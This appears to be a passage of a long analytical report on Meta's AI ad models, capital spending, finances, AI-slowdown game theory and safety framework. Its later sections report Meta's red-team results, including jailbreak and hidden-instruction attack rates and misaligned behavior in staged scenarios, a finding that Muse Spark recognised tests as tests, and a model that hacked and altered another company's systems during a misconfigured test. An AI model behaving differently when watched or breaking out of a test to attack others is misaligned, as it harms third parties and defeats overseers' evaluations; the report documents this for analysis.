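| Shoe shop | $20 per sale | 0.5 sales | $10 | 0.5 sales | $10 |
| Game | $4 per download | 2 downloads | $8 | 2 downloads | $8 |
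| Hotel | $60 per booking | 0.1 bookings | $6 | 0.3 bookings | $18 |

With the old model, the shoe shop wins. In a simple auction the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up, so Meta earns $8. The new model takes into account that these people have been watching videos about Lisbon, where the hotel is, and correctly triples its estimate of bookings. The hotel now wins and pays $10 to beat the shoe shop. Meta earns 25% more from the same space, and the hotel pays $10 for bookings worth $18 to it.

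A better prediction can also lower the price. If the new model predicted that these people would hardly ever buy shoes or download games, the other two ads might be worth only $2 each. The hotel would then win the space for $2, and Meta would lose three-quarters of its income from it. Meta would make up the loss only if hotels noticed how cheap their bookings had become and raised their budgets. The full effect of a better model therefore depends on how advertisers respond, and their response can take months.

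### Meta's ad models and the gains it reports

Meta has too many ads to run its most accurate models on all of them for every person, so it chooses in stages. Andromeda first cuts millions of ads down to a few thousand candidates, which more precise models then rank. GEM, a very large model trained on how people have responded to ads, passes what it has learned to the smaller models used in the ad auction. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results*, GenRecs predicts which ads will suit a person even when an ad is too new to have a track record. Lattice replaces many specialized models with fewer general ones, so that data from one type of ad improves predictions for others.

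The gains in this table come from Hutchinson, VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary* of an earnings call, and a Chinese translation of the October 2026 call in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). A conversion is a sale or another action the advertiser wants.

| Change | Gain reported by Meta | Quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements to ad ranking | 8.3% more clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook | Q2 2026 |
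| Andromeda improvements | 14% higher ad quality on Facebook | Q3 2025 |
| Lattice extended to ads for apps | About 3% more conversions | Q3 2025 |
| New model for the final ranking | 2% more conversions on Instagram | Q3 2025 |
| More relevant Reels on Instagram | Over 4% more viewing time | Q3 2026 |
| New way of finding posts on Facebook | 1% more viewing time for Reels | Q3 2026 |

These are Meta's own experiments, and Meta decides which results to publish. Experiments on ads can also exaggerate gains when both groups of users share an advertiser's budget. For example, an advertiser might have $1,000 a day to spend while Meta uses a new model for half its users. If the advertiser wins more auctions with the new model, it spends more of the $1,000 on that half and has less left for ads to the other half. Sales then rise in one group partly because they fall in the other. Meta can prevent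 this by giving each group a separate share of the budget, but the percentages alone don't show whether it did.

An increase in conversions also doesn't raise Meta's revenue by the same percentage. Some of the buyers would have bought anyway, and advertisers may keep part of the benefit by paying less for ads per sale.

### How much of the growth comes from AI?

Meta's advertising revenue rose 26%, from $50.08 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $63.06 billion a year later, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Meta showed 10% more ads at an average price 14% higher, which together account for the growth, allowing for rounding (1.10 × 1.14 = 1.254).

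The number of people using Meta's apps grew 3%, so each person saw about 7% more ads. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, said on the call that people spent more time in the apps and that Meta adjusted how many ads it showed. She attributed the higher prices to better ad performance and a stronger economy than a year earlier. Prices would have risen further if Meta hadn't added so many ads in places where they sell cheaply.

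If AI caused all of the increase in ads per person and in price, it added about 22%, or $11 billion in the quarter. That estimate is too high, because the economy also helped and Meta can show more ads without AI. If AI caused half of each increase, it added about 11%, or $5.4 billion. The half is an assumption, and Meta hasn't published the data needed to measure AI's actual share.

Some evidence supports choosing a low figure. Meta's revenue had also grown by 26% a year earlier, with the two parts reversed: 14% more ads and a 10% higher price. Capital expenditure has since risen by 80% without revenue growing any faster. But spending on computing takes time to show results, and 26% growth is harder for a larger company. Meta's competitors are also improving their ad systems, so without its own improvements Meta might have lost business to them.

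Most of this income doesn't come from the models Alexandr Wang's lab builds, and Meta could have made most of its advertising gains without Muse. An ad-ranking model takes data about a person and an ad and returns a probability, whereas a language model produces text.

But the two are becoming more closely connected. Facebook's new way of finding posts uses techniques from language models. It labels posts by meaning and generates suggestions from those labels, so it can find a good post before many people have reacted to it. Zuckerberg said Meta had also begun testing whether Muse Wonder could improve the recommendation and ad systems on its own. If it can, some of the cost of building Wonder will have been an investment in advertising.

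### What the spending does to profit

Meta's capital expenditure fell in 2023 and has risen steeply since. The 2026 row uses Meta's forecasts for full-year spending and fourth-quarter revenue.

| Year | Capital expenditure | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $32.0 billion | 27% |
| 2023 | $28.1 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $39.2 billion | 24% |
| 2025 | $72.2 billion | 36% |
| 2026 | $135–145 billion | 53–57% |

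Meta had spent only about $86 billion of this by the end of September, according to 凤凰网's *Meta财报炸场，AI助手六周狂揽千万用户* (2026). It would have to spend $49 billion to $59 billion in the fourth quarter, compared with $34.9 billion in the third.

This spending reduces profit gradually, because a company records a server's cost as depreciation over the years it expects to use it. If servers last five and a half years, buying $100 billion of them lowers profit by about $18 billion a year. Meta's 2026 purchases will therefore reduce its profits into the next decade.

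Meta's third-quarter profit fell because it recorded a $9.9 billion charge for its August settlement with US state attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health.

| | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Q3 2026 without the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $51.2 billion | $64.6 billion | $64.6 billion |
| Costs | $30.7 billion | $51.6 billion | $41.7 billion |
| Operating profit | $20.5 billion | $13.0 billion | $22.9 billion |
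| Profit as a share of revenue | 40% | 20% | 35% |

Without the settlement, operating profit would have risen 11% instead of falling 37%. But costs would still have risen 36%, faster than revenue. That is an increase of $11 billion, compared with $13.4 billion in extra revenue. Li named infrastructure as one of the main causes, including depreciation and computing power rented from other companies. She also mentioned the cost of using other developers' AI models.

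Meta may face more legal costs. On the day it published these results, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, Gerut reported. Meta plans to appeal. The penalty is larger than a normal quarter's operating profit, but it is unrelated to the returns on Meta's AI spending.

### Does the advertising gain cover the cost?

By Zuckerberg's estimate, which Wallace reported, Meta would pay between $50 billion and $60 billion to build an AI data center of one gigawatt, and then about $15 billion a year to run it. Electricity for a gigawatt costs only about half a billion dollars a year at $60 per megawatt-hour, so the $15 billion probably includes the declining value of the chips.

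At those prices, the $72 billion Meta spent in 2025 would buy about 1.3 gigawatts, which would cost about $20 billion a year to operate. If AI caused half the rise in ads per person and in ad prices, it added about $21 billion a year to advertising revenue, just enough to cover that cost. The roughly $140 billion Meta is spending in 2026 would buy about 2.5 gigawatts and add another $38 billion a year in operating costs. To cover that from advertising, AI would have to add almost twice as much revenue the following year as it did in this one.

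This calculation is rough, since not all of Meta's capital expenditure goes to AI data centers. Still, it suggests why people reading the same accounts disagree. Advertising could plausibly have repaid the 2025 spending, but it would have to do much better to repay the 2026 spending without new products.

### Where the cash comes from

Meta's free cash flow, which is the cash its business brings in minus capital expenditure, fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to -$2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The business brought in $32.8 billion in cash, about $2.8 billion more than a year earlier, but capital expenditure rose by $15.5 billion. The settlement explains little of the change, because Meta will pay the states over a decade.

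The fourth quarter will probably be worse. Even at the low end of Meta's forecast for capital expenditure, free cash flow will be negative unless the business brings in about 50% more cash than it did in the third quarter.

Meta can borrow to fill such a gap. At the end of September it had $82.4 billion in cash and securities and $83.7 billion of debt. Its debt was up from $28.8 billion at the end of 2024, but was still less than the $97 billion of cash its business brought in during the first nine months of 2026.

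The reported debt leaves out much of what Meta has promised to pay. In 2025, for example, it set up a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl to own its Louisiana data center. Meta kept a 20% stake and rents the site, so the money borrowed to build it doesn't count as Meta's debt. Dina cites a study by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that put Meta's off-balance-sheet debt at about $420 billion, including $27 billion for that site. That is five times the reported debt and about three years of cash from the business. Meta will pay over many years and gets the use of the buildings in return, but it can't easily cancel the payments if AI disappoints. Moadel (2026) reports in *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat* that Meta's commitments for computing power and data center leases have also grown considerably since July.

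The nonvoting shares planned for January 2027 will not raise money at first, because Meta will give existing shareholders one for each share they own. Meta can sell more later. In late October, it listed share sales among its possible sources of funding, along with debt, partnerships and its own cash, according to 东方财富网's *Meta预计2026年资本开支最高1450亿美元* (2026). The company was then worth about $1.7 trillion, so selling new shares worth 3% of that could raise $50 billion, about the price of a one-gigawatt data center.

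第一财经's *Meta将资本支出预期上调50亿美元* (2026) reported that Meta declined to give a spending figure for 2027, but said it would keep investing heavily and expected strong revenue growth. Gerut cites a forecast that technology companies' capital expenditure will rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027. If Meta's capital expenditure rose at the same rate, it would reach about $213 billion. Cash from Meta's business grew 22% in the first nine months of 2026, and another year of growth at that rate would bring it to about $165 billion.

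Meta would then be short by about $50 billion, which a company of its size can borrow. A second year of the same growth rates would widen the gap to about $120 billion. So Meta can afford its current spending, and probably another large increase, but it can't let spending grow by half every year while its cash grows by a fifth.

### Selling AI directly

Meta doesn't report its income from AI subscriptions or from developers who pay to use its models. In the third quarter, its apps earned $1.1 billion from sources other than advertising, mostly paid WhatsApp messages and subscriptions. That was 59% more than a year earlier, but still less than 2% of Meta's revenue. The quarter ended before Meta released Muse Wonder, its best model, so these figures are little help in predicting how well it will sell.

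At that rate, the apps bring in a total of $4.4 billion a year from everything except advertising. OpenAI said its annualized revenue was above $20 billion at the end of 2025, and Anthropic reported $14 billion in February 2026. Both have grown since, so Meta's AI sales are very small compared with theirs. But neither company has an advertising business the size of Meta's, and both have relied on investors to help pay for their computing.

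Zuckerberg plans to use each model in as many ways as possible. Training is a large fixed cost, and each additional way of selling the model helps recover it. According to Wallace, Zuckerberg confirmed in the summer of 2026 that Meta is also building a cloud business to sell AI computing power. For now, Meta also rents computing power from other companies, so it is unclear how much it will have to spare.

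According to 网易's *Meta电话会* (2026), Zuckerberg said that Meta's apps earn hundreds of dollars a year from each American user and that he expects the Muse assistant to eventually earn more.

That is an ambitious target, because most people would use Muse for free. Suppose Meta charged businesses 5% of the sales Muse brought them. To earn $200 a year from one user, Meta would need that person to spend $4,000 through Muse, or place 20 orders at the current average of about $200. Only about a quarter of users shop with Muse, so if fees were the only income, each shopper would have to place 80 such orders a year for Meta to average $200 across all users. Subscriptions would reduce the number of orders needed. Muse also has to become much cheaper to run, and Li said Meta was working on this by using smaller models and computing capacity that would otherwise be idle.

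### Could shopping agents undermine the ads?

Muse could also reduce Meta's ad revenue. Someone who asks an agent to find running shoes may spend less time scrolling past ads for them. The shoe shop in the auction example was willing to pay $20 for a sale, but a 5% fee on a $100 pair would bring Meta only $5.

Like Zuckerberg, Li expects customers' agents to deal directly with businesses' agents in the long run, instead of navigating websites. For a pair of shoes, the photo would then matter less than the price, size and delivery date. Meta could let shops pay to have Muse recommend their products, but users would have good reason to distrust an agent that took money to favor a seller.

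The danger is probably greater for Google's search ads, which reach people who already know what they want. Many of Meta's ads show people things they weren't looking for, and an agent that waits for instructions doesn't replace those. Muse is also still far too small to affect Meta's advertising much.

Meta has a good reason to build the agent even if it reduces ad revenue. If people are going to shop through agents anyway, Meta would rather earn a small fee from Muse than nothing from a competitor's agent.

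### Is this the metaverse again?

Mike Proulx, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, saw "a bit of similarity" between Meta's AI spending and the metaverse because Meta was "once again spending ahead of proven product demand". Tangermann quoted the remark in July 2026, when Meta's shares had fallen more than 11% in five days. Moadel says that Alphabet and Microsoft rent computing power to outside customers, who help pay for their data centers, while Meta has to rely on its own apps and new products.

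In late 2025, Morningstar said it understood investors' fears but was "not as pessimistic", and estimated that the shares were worth $850. It attributed most of that quarter's 10% rise in ad prices to better ad performance. It also argued that Meta needed its own models because paying to run someone else's would be uneconomic for a company with so many users. That is a good argument against renting a closed model, but a weaker one for building a frontier model, since Meta could run a free open-weight model on its own servers.

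Meta's share price doesn't clearly show whether AI has paid off. The shares rose more than 5% on the evening of the October results, then fell 3% the next morning to about $677. A fund that tracks large technology companies also fell that morning, by 2%, so little of the drop was specific to Meta.

As with the metaverse, Meta is building before it knows what customers will pay for. But most of Reality Labs' spending could not help Facebook or Instagram, whereas chips bought for Muse can also rank posts and ads. Zuckerberg says more computing still helps Meta's existing business. Having this other use for the chips makes a complete loss much less likely.

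The possible loss is larger, though, because Meta's capital expenditure in 2026 is more than seven times what it expects Reality Labs to lose. Selling spare capacity would also be hardest when Meta most needed to, because if demand for AI fell, other companies would have spare chips too and rental prices would drop. According to Dina, the International Monetary Fund has warned of a similar "wrong-way risk" in AI deals, where the investments lose value just when the promised revenue fails to arrive.

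Li told investors that the newer AI projects would take longer to pay back than projects in the existing business. More quarters of strong advertising growth therefore won't show whether the Muse models were worth building. Non-advertising revenue would be better evidence, and it would have to grow almost ninefold to match the $38 billion a year that the capacity bought in 2026 could cost to operate.

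## What does Meta's return do to efforts to slow AI down?

When Meta released Muse Wonder in October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and others were already calling for an industry-wide slowdown. AI safety researchers call this "pacing the frontier", and hope it would give people time to learn how to control AI before it becomes much more capable. Forlini (2026) suggested in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* that Meta could make a slowdown impossible, because Zuckerberg rejects the idea and Meta's models are now good enough for his opposition to matter.

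### Why one more company matters

Suppose each lab can hold back or continue. The points in this table are invented and show how good each outcome is for one lab.

| | All other labs hold back | At least one other lab continues |
|---|---|---|
| This lab holds back | 3 | 0 |
| This lab continues | 4 | 1 |

If every lab holds back, each gets 3 points. A lab that continues alone takes the lead and gets 4. If a lab holds back while another continues, it loses customers and is no safer, so it gets 0, but it would get 1 by continuing too. Each lab therefore gains a point by continuing, whatever the others do, so they all continue and get 1 instead of 3.

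In this version, known as a prisoner's dilemma, Meta's return makes no difference, because the other labs would have continued anyway. The October argument needs labs that would hold back if they could count on everyone else. A lab that takes the danger seriously might value shared restraint at 5 instead of 3. It should then hold back if it thinks the chance that all the others will is above 50%. (If that chance is q, holding back is worth 5q on average and continuing is worth 4q + (1 − q).)

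Suppose this lab has two rivals and gives each an independent 80% chance of holding back. There is then a 64% chance that both will, so the lab holds back too. If Meta joins the race with only a 50% chance of holding back, the chance that all three rivals will falls to 32% and the lab continues, so Meta can prevent a slowdown that every other lab wants.

Forlini, who calls this the problem of "the weakest link," overstates it by saying a slowdown without Meta could effectively be no slowdown. If the leaders stopped and Meta didn't, the frontier would stand still until Meta caught up. Meta was about three to five months behind in early December, so the pause would be short but real. When Meta was further behind, the leaders could have paused for longer before it overtook them.

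Even if Meta joined an agreement to slow AI down, the agreement might gain little extra time without a Chinese lab, because China's Moonshot AI has a model about as good as the ordinary Muse Wonder.

### What the table leaves out

Governments can change the payoffs. If fines or lost sales took two points from a lab that continued, holding back would be the better choice in both columns, even if Meta disagreed with the purpose. Some members of the US Congress want a law of this kind. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) mentions a bill to limit the development of superintelligence, and a narrower one that would require developers to keep a way to shut their systems down.

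The table also assumes that each lab knows what the others are doing. But training happens in private data centers, and a lab could describe almost any research as product development. Labs that can't check on each other may continue in case the others do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving independent evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised such access too. That would make cheating harder to hide, but only at the labs that take part.

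Labs also deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose a lab that breaks an agreement gets 4 points once and then 1 in every later round, because the others stop cooperating. A lab that keeps the agreement gets 3 every time. Keeping the agreement is better for the lab as long as it values each round at least a third as much as the one before, which isn't demanding. But this reasoning fails if a single round could give one lab a permanent lead, and a slowdown would then be harder to sustain. That might happen once AI does most AI research, a prospect that also makes many people want a slowdown.

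### What Zuckerberg and Wang have said

Zuckerberg set out his position on August 10, 2026, in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He thinks the main danger is that a few people, companies or governments, or an AI itself, will have sole control of superintelligence. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but that justice would be fairer than it is now if everyone had one. He therefore wants to distribute superintelligence widely so that people and their AI agents keep each other in check.

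He warned that delaying American models "even by a month" could put the country's lead at risk. But he said taking longer might be safer if American labs were more than a few months ahead, and that labs should coordinate and adjust if a self-improving AI showed signs of harmful behavior.

Platformer objected that Zuckerberg had redefined AI safety as a question of who holds power, when the more basic question is whether anyone can control these systems. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports a similar complaint from Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to pause advanced AI development.

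The objection is a good one. Superintelligent lawyers would make trials fairer because a judge and a legal system have authority over both sides, but nothing similar has authority over rival superintelligences. Competition is also a poor defense where attacking is easier than defending. Zuckerberg accepts that biological risk has few precedents and says Meta should change its approach if harmful examples begin to appear, but with a new disease, the first example could be a catastrophe.

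In October, in an interview with the Financial Times on the release of Muse Wonder, Zuckerberg again rejected a coordinated slowdown, according to Forlini.

Alexandr Wang sounded much more worried on November 22, after an Anthropic employee announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous maths problem, made with Claude. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," Wang wrote on X. Euronews' *Claude cracks famous maths problem, prompting safety warning from Meta* (2026) also reported the line. According to Giella, he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or of AI a thousand times more capable than humans in every field. He accused the industry of "lazy thinking" for treating superintelligence as inevitable, and called for "meaningfully" different actions from the default path, though not for a pause.

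Meta did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security that month, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). This is weak evidence of Meta's view of a slowdown, because the declaration set no common limits on risk and Google didn't sign it either.

On November 30, OpenAI's leaders proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. So Meta's return hadn't stopped its competitors from trying to coordinate. Eight days earlier, Wang had made a remark about AI a thousand times more capable than people, which suggests he might have some sympathy with the aim.

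### Does Meta want to limit AI that improves itself?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system makes itself better, then uses its new abilities to improve itself further. Meta did not call for a ban on it in Zuckerberg's essay or in the posts by Wang that Giella quotes. Wang said Zuckerberg had instead asked all labs, including Meta, to use "the vast majority of compute towards serving people and customers".

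That is a loose limit on the share of computing power. In the essay, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta and others should put enough into self-improvement "to remain competitive". If rivals put more into it, Meta presumably will too, which brings back the problem in the payoff table. Tech Policy Press also criticized the plan for letting the companies decide how to divide their computing power.

Another weakness is that, by Zuckerberg's own numbers, a "vast majority" of computing power is not nearly enough for people unless a self-improving system's discoveries spread quickly. He suggests that such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. If the world had 100 units of computing power and the system held 10 of them and kept its discoveries to itself, its share would be equivalent to 1,000 units, while everyone else had 90. To keep it from outweighing everyone else combined,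 people would have to hold its share below about 1%.

### Meta's safety rules

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in 2025, covering cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. In 2026 it replaced this with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which adds loss of control. This means that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and can't feasibly regain that ability. Meta looks for signs that it has lost the ability to test a model properly before release or to monitor it in use, since either failure could lead to loss of control.

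The framework sorts models by their risk before safeguards:

- **Moderate or lower:** the model could not substantially contribute to a catastrophe in any of Meta's scenarios. Meta can release it.
- **High:** releasing the model could substantially contribute to one. Meta must first show that safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.
- **Critical:** even developing the model further could contribute, or releasing it would make a catastrophe possible in a way that Meta can't prevent. Meta may continue development only if the risks are "within acceptable levels".

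Meta's framework gives the company a good deal of discretion. Meta decides what is acceptable, and it promises to protect a critical model's weights only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". The framework also authorizes Wang, the chief AI officer, to approve releases, although he runs the lab that builds the models.

In August Zuckerberg said Meta was giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria and review whether each release met them. This is an improvement, but he holds a majority of the votes that elect those directors.

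### What the safety tests found

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the first Muse model "high" for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, because Meta couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon. The safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and watching for users who keep making them. With these safeguards, Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower", the same rating it gave for cybersecurity and loss of control. In June, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* reached similar conclusions about a version that uses several agents to reason for longer.

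Muse Spark was very good at refusing direct requests. It turned down 98% of those in one biology test, compared with 95% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75% for GPT-5.4. It did less well when testers used tricks or gave it tools. These are Meta's results, in percent, and lower is safer:

| What the testers measured | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts to talk the model into forbidden answers | 44.6 | 37.6 | 31.7 | 81.7 |
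| Successful attempts to get help with cyberattacks | 9.0 | 59.0 | 31.7 | 32.8 |
| Harmful tasks the model carried out as an agent | 26.0 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 21.6 |
| Successful attacks using instructions hidden in what the agent reads | 11.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Misaligned behavior in staged scenarios | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 |

Meta treated the agent results as a baseline for the future, since people couldn't yet connect Muse Spark to the tools most of these attacks require. Five months later, Meta launched the Muse assistant, which reads people's email and shops for them. The company had moved on to newer models by then, but hidden instructions are a much more serious threat to an assistant that can spend money.

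Apollo Research, an outside safety lab, found that Muse Spark identified tests as tests more often than any other model it had examined. A model that detects a test could behave better during it than in normal use. Meta investigated and found some effect on behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous capabilities.

The cybersecurity rating was reassuring partly because Muse Spark wasn't very good at hacking. It solved 65% of the challenges in one test, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93%. That reason no longer held by October, when the testing firm Vals ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks, Forlini reported. Meta told Fried that it had strengthened Wonder's safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. Meta planned to publish a short model card on launch day and a fuller report later.

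### The model that hacked a company

On August 5, 2026, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company during a cybersecurity test. Such tests normally run in a sandbox, a closed environment. Meta blamed its testing partner for an error that gave the model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Mann that the model changed the company's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*).

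Two days later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Zuckerberg to ask how Meta contains its models, detects unusual behavior, and decides when to reduce a model's safeguards for testing.

The incident shows that a model can do damage before its developer has decided whether it is safe to release, and a review just before launch can't prevent that. It doesn't show that Meta was less careful than its competitors. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face shortly before, and Anthropic found that Claude had hacked three organizations during its own tests, according to Fortune (2026).

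### Did catching up make Meta more careful?

Meta certainly has more safety procedures than it did when Llama 4 came out. It tests for loss of control, publishes long reports that include unflattering results, and lets outsiders examine some models. The Future of Life Institute had given Meta an F for safety in December 2024 and a D in July 2025, so there was plenty of room to improve. (Both grades came before the Muse models, from an organization that opposes Meta's strategy.)

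The change may be a response to a 2025 California law rather than to competition. The law requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, assess the risks of using their models internally, and protect whistleblowers. Meta's new framework covers all three.

Other outside evidence is thin. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* grades how much the company discloses about things like training data, not how safe its models are. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* reports that Muse Spark chose risky actions less often than comparable models. But Meta ran that test itself, and the university developed it with Scale AI, which Meta partly owns.

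Meta also shows signs of haste. Its safety report on Muse Spark is dated April 28, which is 20 days after the model came out, and the full report on Wonder was also due after Wonder's release. In October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a descendant of the model it had rated "high" before safeguards. By publishing the weights, Meta gave up one of those safeguards, which was monitoring users.

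Meta takes more precautions than it used to, but its models are also riskier. If its directors held back a model that Zuckerberg wanted to sell, that would be much better evidence that the company is being careful than another report.
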